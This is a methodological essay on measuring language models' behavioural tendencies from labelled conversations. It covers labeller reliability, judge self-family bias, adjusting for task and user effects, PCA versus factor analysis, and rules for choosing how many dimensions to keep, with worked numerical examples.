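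The sample was also too small to test most of the labels. Eighty conversations with about four labels each contain about 320 labels, so reviewers saw at most a tenth of the 3,307. And since each conversation received only one verdict, the study can't show how often two reviewers would have agreed, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Friedman and colleagues tested for omissions more directly. Two judges rated sets of themes that people or models had extracted from the same texts, without knowing the source of each set. They scored completeness and concision separately, so a labeller couldn't do well by listing everything. The judges could not tell the people's themes from the models' better than chance, though the test covered only 32 texts.

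### When people disagree about a text

A stricter check is human double-coding, in which two or more people label the same responses independently, without seeing the model's labels. The percentage of responses on which they agree can mislead, especially for rare labels. Two people who each tick a label in a random 1% of responses will agree on about 98% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1. In this example, the observed and expected disagreement are both about 2%, so alpha is about 0.

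For values, agreement can be very low. Although Epstein and colleagues trained and tested their raters first, two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.20. The correlation between GPT-4o and a person was 0.17. Epstein and colleagues consider the measure harsh, because most of the 19 ratings are zero and a small change in one can alter the whole ranking. But some of the disagreement was systematic, since for eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held a value themselves predicted how readily they saw it in a post. Humility and caring were the most disputed, and both are close to labels at the poles of Anthropic's axes. Short posts without context are probably harder to judge than an assistant's reply to a known request, so agreement on replies may be higher.

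Results from classification tasks in political science are more encouraging. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no tasks from 14 published studies and each labelled the same 100 texts per task, without conferring. They gave the same texts and codebooks to 13 language models. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the three humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most about the texts that also divided the humans. A clearer codebook raised agreement among the humans and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review.

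That result doesn't hold for every kind of text. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), pairs of models had an average kappa (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.23, against 0.57 for people. The gap was widest on the question humans found easiest, which was whether a text described people singing in time with each other. So researchers need to test a labeller on their own codebook. Anthropic likewise says that the published accuracy figures for its analysis tool come from labelling the topics of conversations and do not support the tool's labels for Claude's behaviour.

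If people's labels match each other but not the model's, the model isn't applying the label reliably. If people's labels don't match each other either, the label is too vague, and researchers should define it better or drop it.

### Labellers and their own model family

In both Anthropic studies, Claude labelled Claude's replies. Huang and colleagues suggest that Claude may be too ready to find "helpful" behaviour, because its training emphasises helpfulness, but that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind a reply.

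Most of the evidence on family bias comes from models that judge which answer is better, a slightly different task from ticking labels. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families judge pairs of answers by other models from those families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others confuses bias with quality. On that measure the Qwen judge looked heavily biased and the Yi judge not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62% support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others, while Yi's got 50% from the Yi judge and 42% from the others, a bias of 8 percentage points in each case. The average across the four families was 6.7 points. Familiarity may partly explain the bias, since text from a judge's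 own family was easier for it to predict.

Other studies disagree about how large the bias is. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymising transcripts offers little protection.

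*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, reports that apparent self-preference among ten judges disappeared under controls. In the raw scores, three judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, clearly favoured their own work, and two clearly marked it down. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes one way raw scores can mislead. A judge may approve its own wrong answer simply because the problem is too hard for it. A fair test has to check whether the judge approves wrong answers from a model of similar ability just as often.

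The bias is probably small for most judges, but the differences between Claude models are small too. If half of all responses showed a given label and Sonnet 4.6 applied it 6.7 percentage points too often to its own replies, its average on that label would rise by 0.13 standard deviations. By comparison, its whole lean towards warmth was 0.17 standard deviations. A bias that applied equally to all Claude models would not affect comparisons between them.

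To check whether a finding depends on which model does the labelling, researchers can have a model from another developer label the same responses. The two labellers need not apply a label equally often, since one may be stricter. But if Sonnet 4.6 is rated warmer than Opus 4.7 only when a Claude model does the labelling, the finding fails the check.

Anthropic made a swap of this kind in *Measuring political bias in Claude* by having GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had graded for even-handedness. The two differed most over Meta's Llama 4. When the researchers read the cases, they found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. The graders had interpreted the same instructions differently, which doesn't look like favouritism by either. The swap showed that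 the grades depended on the grader, but the researchers had to read the responses to find out why.

### Labels across languages

A labeller may also read some languages better than others, and might miss a dry joke in Dutch, for example. Huang and colleagues used short English keywords to summarise values from conversations in all languages, and they warn that this may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

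Researchers can translate the same conversations and label every copy, as The Decoder says Anthropic did with 800 of them. If the copies in one language are regularly labelled warm more often, either the labeller judges that language differently or the translation made the text warmer. People who speak both languages can check by labelling both versions. If they find them equally warm, the difference comes from the labeller. The test also needs enough examples of each label. A label that occurs in 1% of responses will turn up in about eight of 800 conversations, which is too few to show whether the labeller misses it in, say, Hindi.

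## Separating the assistant's tendencies from the task and the user

Even with perfectly accurate labels, the axes could describe what people ask for rather than how an assistant answers. Upset users tend to get warm replies, and users who send code tend to get rigorous ones. Unless researchers control for the task and the user, warmth and rigor can end up at opposite ends of an axis even when the assistant never sacrifices one for the other.

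### A correlation that comes from the tasks

In an invented set of 1,000 conversations, half are emotional support and half are code review. In emotional support, 80% of replies show warmth and 20% show rigor. In code review, 20% show warmth and 80% show rigor. Within each task the two labels are independent, so warm replies are rigorous as often as replies that aren't warm.

| Labels shown | Emotional support | Code review | All replies |
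|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Warmth only | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Rigor only | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| Neither | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If the two labels were unrelated overall, 250 replies would have both, but only 160 have both, and the correlation is −0.36. PCA on the two columns would give an axis from warmth to rigor that explains 68% of the variance, but that axis captures only the difference between two kinds of request.

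Subtracting each task's average fixes this. A warm reply then counts as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in emotional support, but as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in code review, where warmth is rarer. A reply without warmth counts as −0.8 in emotional support and −0.2 in code review. Subtracting the task averages for rigor as well brings the correlation between the two columns to zero, which removes the axis.

Differences between tasks can also hide a real trade-off. Suppose warmth and rigor each appear in 70% of replies about essays and 30% of replies about packing lists, with a correlation of −0.19 within each task. Because both are more common in replies about essays, the overall correlation is zero.

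Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models are given different mixes of tasks. If two models both show rigor in 80% of code review replies and 20% of other replies, but code review makes up 70% of the first model's conversations and 30% of the second's, the first will show rigor in 62% of its replies and the second in 38%, even if they would answer every request identically.

Value labels from real conversations depend heavily on the task. Huang and colleagues found "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Even "transparency", which varied least across tasks, had a standard deviation larger than its average.

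Their users chose the tasks, so the requests differed in many ways at once. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the question fixed and changed only the task around it. Five models chose between pairs of countries on questions such as which had the more interesting culture. They answered either with no task attached or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A model's choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two of these contexts. When asked the bare question, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across contexts. Researchers therefore can't treat a test prompt with no task attached as a neutral baseline.

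### Adjustment by regression

Subtracting averages is easy when the task is the only thing to remove. Researchers usually want to control for the topic and the user's values too, as Anthropic did in its July 2026 study of Claude, and the three overlap. For example, many support conversations are about grief, and many grieving users say they value kindness. Subtracting the averages for task, topic and user values in turn would remove much of the same warmth three times.

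Regression estimates all the effects together. For warmth, the equation is:

warmth = baseline + effect of task + effect of topic + effect of user's values + remainder

The method picks the effects that minimise the sum of the squared remainders. The effect of code review is then the difference it makes among conversations with similar topics and user values. Researchers do this for every label and replace the ones and zeros in the table with the remainders. If task is the only variable in the equation, this is the same as subtracting each task's average.

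### Why the equation needs a term for the model

The most detailed published example concerns agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands and reading the output. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that come from the model rather than from its circumstances. One such circumstance is the harness, the software that runs the agent, gives it tools and passes the results back. The same model can behave differently in different harnesses.

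For each measured feature of a run, such as the share of its behaviour that is planning, they fitted a mixed-effects model:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

Here y is the feature's value in one run and μ is the baseline. The terms α and β are fixed effects, so each task and each harness gets its own constant. The term γ is a random effect, which makes the equation "mixed". It treats the models' tendencies as draws from a normal distribution around zero, so the estimate for a model with few or erratic runs moves towards the average. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) calls this partial pooling. The term e is whatever remains, including chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10–34% of the variance in output came from random sampling within a model.

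Including γ makes it possible to remove the effects of task and harness without also removing the model's tendencies. Suppose planning makes up 60% of model P's behaviour and 40% of model Q's, whatever the harness. Harness A has 90 runs by P and 10 by Q, and harness B has 10 by P and 90 by Q. Planning then averages 58% in A and 42% in B. Without γ, this 16-point difference is treated as a harness effect, and subtracting it shrinks the gap between the models from 20 points to about 7. With γ, the harness effect is estimated by comparing the same model in both harnesses. That effect is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the gap almost unchanged.

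This only works if several models share a harness. If only one model ran in a harness, the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's, so Zhao and colleagues dropped such harnesses. They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from the feature's values in the remaining runs, then added back the average of those effects to keep the feature's overall mean the same.

### From 345,667 runs to 79 features

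Zhao and colleagues started with 345,667 trajectories (complete records of agent runs) from 21 public benchmarks. They excluded about 132,000 as unsuitable, mostly because they were too short, recorded only the result, or came from models outside the target group, such as versions fine-tuned for one task. They then kept only models that had done at least two kinds of task, and took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses. The cap kept the largest collections from dominating the sample. GAIA, a question-answering benchmark, supplied 65,915 of the original runs and 90 of the final ones. Even so, just over half of the final sample comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

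They measured 318 features of each run. For 211 of them, the open model GPT-OSS-120B read every step and sorted short quotes into ten groups of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning and executing. These "functional" features record how often and when each behaviour occurs, and what tends to follow it. The other 107 are "linguistic" and come from LIWC-22, a dictionary program that mostly calculates the percentage of words in categories such as politeness or negation.

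Each feature then had to pass three tests, the first of which was stability. Zhao and colleagues randomly split each model's runs on a task into halves, averaged the feature in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Averages from half the runs are noisier than averages from all of them, so the researchers corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). They required a corrected value of at least 0.7, a conventional minimum for psychological tests, which corresponds to an uncorrected correlation of about 0.54. This left 179 features.

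The second test was consistency across tasks. Models that score high on a feature in one task should tend to score high on it in others, and the average correlation between tasks had to reach 0.3. People's behaviour in different situations rarely correlates more strongly than that. This test left 118 features.

The third criterion was how well a feature distinguished between models. Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of a feature's adjusted variation, which left 79 features, 31 functional and 48 linguistic. The use of "we" had the highest share, at 49%. By the same measure, differences between Anthropic's three Claude models account for roughly 4% of the variation between deference and caution. The lower figure is unsurprising because these three models come from one company, while Zhao and colleagues compared models from eleven developers.

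Three quarters of the features failed the filter because they were too unstable, too dependent on the task or too similar across models to describe a model. This is more informative than the consistent differences between models on the resulting factors, which are expected because the filter keeps only features on which models differ consistently.

### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues averaged each of the 79 features for each model and ran separate factor analyses on the functional and linguistic ones. Parallel analysis, which keeps only dimensions stronger than those in random data, gave two functional factors and four linguistic ones. Each share in the table is a share of the variance within that factor's own set of features.

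| Factor | Share | A high-scoring agent | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 43% | states its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | 35% | analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | 28% | writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
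| Responsible | 19% | uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | 17% | narrates its checks, with remarks like "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | 7% | uses many negations and words such as "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6, MiniMax M2.1 |

The two functional factors explain 78% of the variance and the four linguistic ones explain 71%, compared with 15% for the Claude axes. Much of the gap comes from the method. Averaging over each model's runs removes most of the variation between runs before the analysis starts. Many functional features are also near-duplicates, such as planning after an evaluation and planning after a reflection.

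To check that no single kind of task produced the factors, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor changed substantially without the software engineering tasks and had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks. Because Terminal-Bench runs are spread over several kinds of task, leaving out one kind never removes that benchmark completely.

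Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice in the published scores, once with its release date in the name and once without, which allows a test of the adjustment. If the adjustment removes the effects of task and harness, the two entries should match. They are within about 0.6 standard deviations of each other on four of the six factors, but on "absolutist" they score −0.66 and 2.38. Different settings could explain this gap, but so could task or harness effects that the equation failed to remove.

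The GPT-OSS-120B labels behind the functional factors are also unreliable. When one person labelled 56 of the same steps, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.30. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 steps as planning and 18 as reasoning, while the person labelled 11 and 8. None of the three tests would catch a systematic error. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B mislabels one model's style of narration as planning, it will do so in both halves of the sample and in every task.

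### Profiles, generations and self-description

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest "planful" score, at 1.98 standard deviations above the average model, but it is 1.07 below average on "deliberate". It announces what it will do next but analyses little of what it has just seen. GPT-5.1 is low on both, at −2.65 and −1.16. It tends to plan once at the start, if at all, and then run long batches of commands.

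Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest of the three models in Anthropic's study of chats. As an agent, it uses less "we" and "please" language than the other two, with a "responsible" score of −1.30 against −1.23 for Opus 4.7 and −0.68 for Opus 4.6. Both results can be true because the measures differ. Adjusting for the tasks in a sample can't show how a model behaves in tasks outside it, and someone who chose Sonnet 4.6 for its warmth in chat might not find it as warm as a coding agent.

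Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less "responsible" (−0.68) and "energetic" (−0.53). In the Claude Sonnet line, the "responsible" score falls from 4.33 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to −0.18 for Sonnet 4 and −1.30 for Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training for agent work rewards terse, plan-driven execution over a conversational style.

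They also say that planfulness directly aids success, since it correlates with task success at 0.38. The correlation can't establish this, because newer models are better at many things besides planning, and any of these could explain why the planful ones succeed more often.

Finally, they compared the factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Models with higher self-reported extraversion were hardly more energetic (0.07), and those with higher self-reported conscientiousness were only slightly more planful (0.12). Self-reported agreeableness had a weak negative correlation with "responsible" (−0.20), where a positive one was expected. None of these correlations was statistically significant. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30. Some of the mismatch may arise because the traits and factors correspond only loosely. For example,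 a model can be agreeable without writing "please" when it enters commands. But Contreras found a similar gap with a questionnaire written specifically for AI assistants, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Adjusting too much

Adding controls to an equation can make an estimate worse. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) distinguishes controls by their place in the chain of causes. Controlling for a variable removes bias if the variable influences both things being compared, as the task does when it affects which model people pick and what kind of reply they get. But if the variable is itself a result of the model's behaviour, controlling for it removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

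The values a user expresses can influence the assistant's replies or be a reaction to them. A user who opens with "be brutally honest" has stated a preference before the assistant replies, but one who writes "I really appreciate the encouragement" in a fourth message may be reacting to the first three replies. Suppose 100 people show a business plan to model A and another 100 show theirs to model B. A encourages 60 of them and B encourages 40. Half of those who get encouragement then say that they value it, and nobody else does. If researchers adjust for this user value, the gap between the models falls from 20 percentage points to about 14, because the regression attributes some of A's encouragement to its users, even when it includes a term for the model.

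Late values can also make the groups of users incomparable. Some people ask for honesty because the assistant has flattered them, and others because they always prefer blunt talk. Most users who ask a frank model for honesty will be those who always prefer blunt talk, and they might get rigorous replies from any model. Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known medical case of the same error. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked died less often than the others. A likely reason is that the others were small because of something worse than smoking, such as malnutrition or a birth defect.

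Assigning users to models at random would not solve the problem, because the user and the model shape the conversation together. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both given a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist soon calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but it can't balance anything that develops later.

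Leaving out user values isn't a good answer either, since assistants often repeat them. Huang and colleagues found that Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases when Claude supported the user's stated values, and in 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. They did not record who expressed a value first, so these figures also include cases where users repeated Claude's values.

A better option is to adjust only for what the user wrote before the first reply. This loses some useful context, such as a user mentioning in the third message that the lease is already signed. If the July 2026 study adjusted for values that users expressed after the first reply, it probably somewhat understates the differences between Claude models.

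### Adjusting too little

Subtracting task averages does not remove differences between tasks that share a coarse label. Suppose "code review" covers equal numbers of replies about beginners' homework, of which 40% are warm and 60% rigorous, and about banking software, of which none are warm and all are rigorous. The averages are still 20% warm and 80% rigorous, as in the first example. But subtracting them leaves a correlation of −0.25 between warmth and rigour among code reviews, even if the two are independent within each group.

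Finer categories fix this, but if they are too fine, each contains too few conversations for a reliable average. Finer categories can also reflect the assistant's behaviour if a language model assigns them after reading the whole conversation. For example, two users might send the same message and get different replies, and the model might label one exchange "encouraging a new business owner" and the other "auditing a business plan". Adjusting for those labels would remove the difference we want to measure. Labelling the task from the user's first message avoids this problem.

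Even with perfect categories, an adjustment like the one for agents can be wrong, because a task can shift some models more than others. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that much of the variation in results on reasoning benchmarks came from particular systems doing well or badly on particular tasks. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by discarding features on which the ranking of models changed too much from task to task. Their profiles therefore omit a habit that a model shows only in, say, customer service, though a company choosing a model for customer service would want to know about it.

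Response length is harder to attribute to the assistant, the task or the user. A longer reply is more likely to show any given label. If each paragraph has a 20% chance of showing warmth and, independently, a 20% chance of showing rigor, a one-paragraph reply shows either label 20% of the time and a five-paragraph reply 67% of the time. In an even mix of the two lengths, warmth and rigor correlate at +0.23, although neither affects the other. With hundreds of labels, this can produce an axis that mostly measures length.

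Adjusting for length removes that axis, but length is also the assistant's choice. A model that explains its reasoning will write more, so the adjustment would also remove some of its lean towards depth. *ReasonBENCH* handled a similar problem by entering the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) into its analysis last, so that length was credited only with variation that task and system left unexplained. Length accounted for 5.7% of the variation in the comparison between reasoning strategies and 0.8% in the comparison between models. For labelled responses, researchers can run the analysis with and without this adjustment. An axis that appears both times measures more than how much the assistant wrote.

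## Extracting the dimensions and deciding how many to keep

After adjusting for task and user, researchers can calculate a correlation for every pair of labels. With 339 labels there are 57,291 pairs, so a computer has to find the axes, but with four labels the same procedure is short enough to do by hand.

### Four labels by hand

Suppose warmth and encouragement have a correlation of 0.4, and so do rigor and accuracy. Each of the first two has a correlation of −0.2 with each of the last two. Suppose also that the researchers have standardised the four labels by subtracting each label's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each label then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4.

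An obvious candidate for PCA's weighted sum with the greatest variance is warmth + encouragement − rigor − accuracy. The four labels contribute 1 each to its variance, or 4 in total. The two pairs of similar labels add 2 × 0.4 each, or 1.6 together. The four mixed pairs add 2 × 0.2 each, or another 1.6, because the minus sign in the sum cancels the minus sign of the correlation. The variance is 7.2. Doubling all the weights would quadruple the variance without changing the axis, so PCA divides it by the sum of the squared weights, which is 4. The result, 1.8, is the axis's eigenvalue, which is the variance it captures when each label has a variance of 1.

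| Weighted sum | Variance | Sum of squared weights | Eigenvalue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warmth + encouragement − rigor − accuracy | 7.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 45% |
| warmth + encouragement + rigor + accuracy | 4.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 25% |
| warmth − encouragement | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 15% |
| rigor − accuracy | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 15% |

These sums are right if multiplying each label's correlations by the weights and adding the results gives back the original weights, all scaled by the same number. For the first axis, warmth gives 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.8 and rigor gives −0.2 − 0.2 − 1 − 0.4 = −1.8. Encouragement gives the same result as warmth, and accuracy the same as rigor, so every weight is multiplied by 1.8, which is the axis's eigenvalue. The weights of the other three sums are likewise multiplied by their own eigenvalues. Four labels have only four such axes that are uncorrelated with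 one another, and no weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 can have a variance above the largest eigenvalue.

The first axis contrasts warmth with rigor and explains 45% of the variance. The second measures how many of the four labels a reply shows, and could easily reflect the reply's length. The last two axes distinguish between labels that usually appear together. A label's loading on an axis is its scaled weight times the square root of the axis's eigenvalue. On the first axis, this gives 0.5 × √1.8 = 0.67 for warmth and encouragement, and −0.67 for rigor and accuracy.

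### The two models in symbols

PCA writes the standardised value z of label j in response i as

z<sub>ij</sub> = l<sub>j1</sub>t<sub>i1</sub> + l<sub>j2</sub>t<sub>i2</sub> + … + l<sub>jp</sub>t<sub>ip</sub>

where t is the response's score on an axis, scaled to a variance of 1, l is the label's loading, and p is the number of labels. With all p axes the equation is exact. Researchers then keep the first few terms and drop the rest.

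The common factor model has only k factors from the start, plus a term for everything specific to the label:

z<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>j1</sub>f<sub>i1</sub> + … + λ<sub>jk</sub>f<sub>ik</sub> + u<sub>ij</sub>

The specific parts u are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so the factors must account for every correlation between labels. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares the two methods for benchmark scores and points out that PCA has no u term, so it can't separate out the part of a benchmark's scores that depends on its wording or required answer format.

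In the four-label example, two factors reproduce all six correlations exactly if each label shares 0.4 of its variance with the others and the remaining 0.6 is specific to that label. Removing the specific variance lowers each eigenvalue by 0.6, to 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. The first factor contrasts warmth with rigor, as the first PCA axis does, but it explains 30% of the total variance instead of 45%, because PCA includes some of the labels' specific variance in its axis.

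The gap narrows with more labels. With 20 labels on each side and the same correlations, PCA would give the first axis 31.5% and factor analysis would still give it 30%, because the specific parts of 40 labels largely average out. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* also found that PCA did surprisingly well compared with two methods based on the factor model. The two methods' results differ most when only a few labels define a dimension, or when the labeller applies some labels much more erratically than others. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) explains that factor analysis, unlike PCA, lets each variable have its own amount of noise. Each of the Claude axes depends on a few dozen labels, so the choice of method probably had little effect on what the axes contrast.

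### Labels that are only present or absent

Both methods start from correlations, and a rare label can't correlate strongly with a common one, as the "helpfulness" example showed. If two labels have rates p and q, where p is the smaller, their correlation can be at most √[p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)], which is 0.33 for rates of 10% and 50%.

Negative correlations have an even tighter limit. Two labels that never occur together have a correlation of −1 if each appears in half of all replies, but only about −0.05 if each appears in 5%. PCA can therefore hardly distinguish rare labels that exclude each other from rare labels that are unrelated. An axis with a real contrast between its ends needs fairly common labels at both.

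An alternative is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each label reflects a continuous quantity, such as the amount of warmth in a reply, and that the labeller ticks the label when this quantity passes a threshold. It also assumes that these hidden quantities follow a normal distribution, and it estimates how strongly two of them correlate from the numbers of replies with both labels, only one, or neither. *French Adaptation of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory in a Belgian French-Speaking Sample* ran PCA on tetrachoric correlations because each of the questionnaire's 40 items had only two possible answers.

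The choice between ordinary and tetrachoric correlations can change how many dimensions appear. Suppose 20 labels all reflect one hidden tendency, and the hidden quantities behind any two of them correlate at 0.5. Ten of the labels are common, appearing in half of all replies, and ten are rare, appearing in 5%. The ordinary correlations are then 0.33 between two common labels, 0.20 between two rare ones and 0.17 between a common label and a rare one. PCA on these correlations finds a second axis, with an eigenvalue of 1.6, that has all the common labels at one pole and all the rare ones at the other. This axis comes only from the difference in how often the labels occur. It disappears with tetrachoric correlations, which are 0.5 for every pair. If a study publishes how often each label occurs, readers can check whether the labels at one pole are simply the rare ones.

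Tetrachoric correlations have their own problems. *Searching for G*, an analysis of a reasoning test, warns that items nearly everyone answers the same way can cause large errors in the estimates. This would happen constantly with value labels. Two unrelated labels that each appear in 0.1% of 309,815 conversations would appear together by chance in an average of 0.3 conversations, so most such pairs would never appear together, which pushes the estimate towards −1. The method also assumes a hidden quantity behind each label, which makes more sense for warmth, which varies by degree, than for "filial piety", which may simply not come up. Subtracting the effects of task and user also turns the ones and zeros into numbers such as 0.2 and −0.8, but the ordinary tetrachoric method needs the original counts. Researchers who adjust the table first, as Anthropic did, will therefore usually end up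 with ordinary correlations and their limits.

### Conversations or models as rows

The same labels can also produce different axes depending on what each row represents. The axes describe how conversations differ if each row is a conversation, and how models differ if each row is a model's average.

In the invented table below, three models each have 100 conversations.

| Model | Both labels | Warmth only | Rigor only | Neither | Total with warmth | Total with rigor |
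|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Q | 15 | 35 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| R | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Within each model, a warm reply is less likely to be rigorous, with correlations of about −0.4. Across all 300 conversations the correlation is −0.27, so PCA on conversations puts warmth and rigor at opposite ends of its first axis. But models that show more warmth on average also show more rigor, with a correlation of +1 among the three model averages, so PCA on models puts both labels at the same end.

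If researchers find the axis from conversations and then average each model's scores, as Anthropic did, all three models get exactly the same position on it, even though R shows both qualities more than twice as often as P. The axis describes a trade-off within each model, but it doesn't show how the models differ from each other.

Psychologists know this problem from studies of people. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* followed people who did a set of mental tasks daily for about half a year. The day-to-day correlations between one person's results did not match the correlations between abilities across people, and they varied from person to person. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* warns that a structure found by comparing people may not describe any individual.

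Averaging also makes the axes seem to explain more, as it did in the study of agents. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instructed three open models to play several hundred roles and ran PCA on the average internal activity for each role. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance among roles. The components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activity across 18,777 individual replies to ordinary chat messages, probably because much of the rest reflected the content and grammar of each reply.

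A table with n rows can produce at most n − 1 axes, so using three Claude models as the rows would give at most two. Anthropic could have used the averages for its 60 combinations of model and language, which would be enough rows for four axes, but those axes would mix differences between languages with differences between models. Researchers with many models can extract one set of axes from conversations and another from model averages. If the two sets match, the axes from conversations can safely be used to describe models; otherwise, the axes from model averages are better for comparing them.

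### How many to keep

PCA always produces as many axes as there are labels, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. The oldest common rule keeps every axis with an eigenvalue above one. Each standardised label has a variance of 1, so an axis with a smaller eigenvalue summarises less than a single label does. In the four-label example, the second eigenvalue is exactly 1.0, so the rule doesn't settle whether to keep that axis. A bigger weakness is that in a finite sample of unrelated labels, roughly half the eigenvalues will be above one by chance alone.

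A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and researchers keep the axes that come before the curve flattens. For eigenvalues of 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, it flattens at the third, which suggests keeping two axes. With hundreds of labels, the curve often has several slight bends or none, so two people can reasonably read it differently.

Parallel analysis compares the table's eigenvalues with those from random data instead of with a fixed threshold of one. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes a version that shuffles each column of the table separately, so that every label keeps its frequency but loses its connection with the others. Researchers repeat the shuffling many times and calculate the eigenvalues each time. They keep the first real axis if its eigenvalue is larger than the first random one, the second if its eigenvalue is larger than the second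 random one, and so on until one fails. The original 1965 version used the average of the random eigenvalues for this comparison, while many researchers now use the 95th percentile, which is stricter. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), the method did well in many comparisons, and most of its errors were to keep too many factors.

Very large samples make this worse, because they leave so little chance variation that tiny dimensions pass. *semanticfa* (2026) analysed 874,434 people's answers to a questionnaire built on the Big Five, and parallel analysis suggested ten factors. The sample size is the likely reason, though the paper did not test this. Contreras's questionnaire for language models had a similar surplus, with 19 factors where he kept five. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) shows how far the rules can disagree on a single large set of measurements of computer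 code:

| Rule | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 21 |
| Eigenvalue above one | 5 |
| Scree plot | 2 to 7 |
| Theory | 6 |

Anthropic's table is large enough to have the same problem. In random data with n rows and p columns, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(p/n))², which is 1.07 for 309,815 conversations and 339 labels. Two labels that correlate at 0.1 with each other and with nothing else form a dimension with an eigenvalue of 1.1, so parallel analysis would keep it. A codebook with both "positivity" and "positive framing" must contain many such pairs. Parallel analysis would almost certainly have kept far more than four dimensions, so four was probably chosen as the number a reader can use. That is reasonable, but the fifth dimension might be nearly as strong as the fourth.

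A list of eigenvalues would show whether it is. Eigenvalues also affect the axes themselves, because PCA doesn't give unique axes when eigenvalues are equal. In the four-label example, the last two axes both have an eigenvalue of 0.6, and an axis along any mixture of "warmth − encouragement" and "rigor − accuracy" would explain just as much variance. If the fourth and fifth Claude axes had almost equal eigenvalues, a slightly different sample could yield a different fourth axis.

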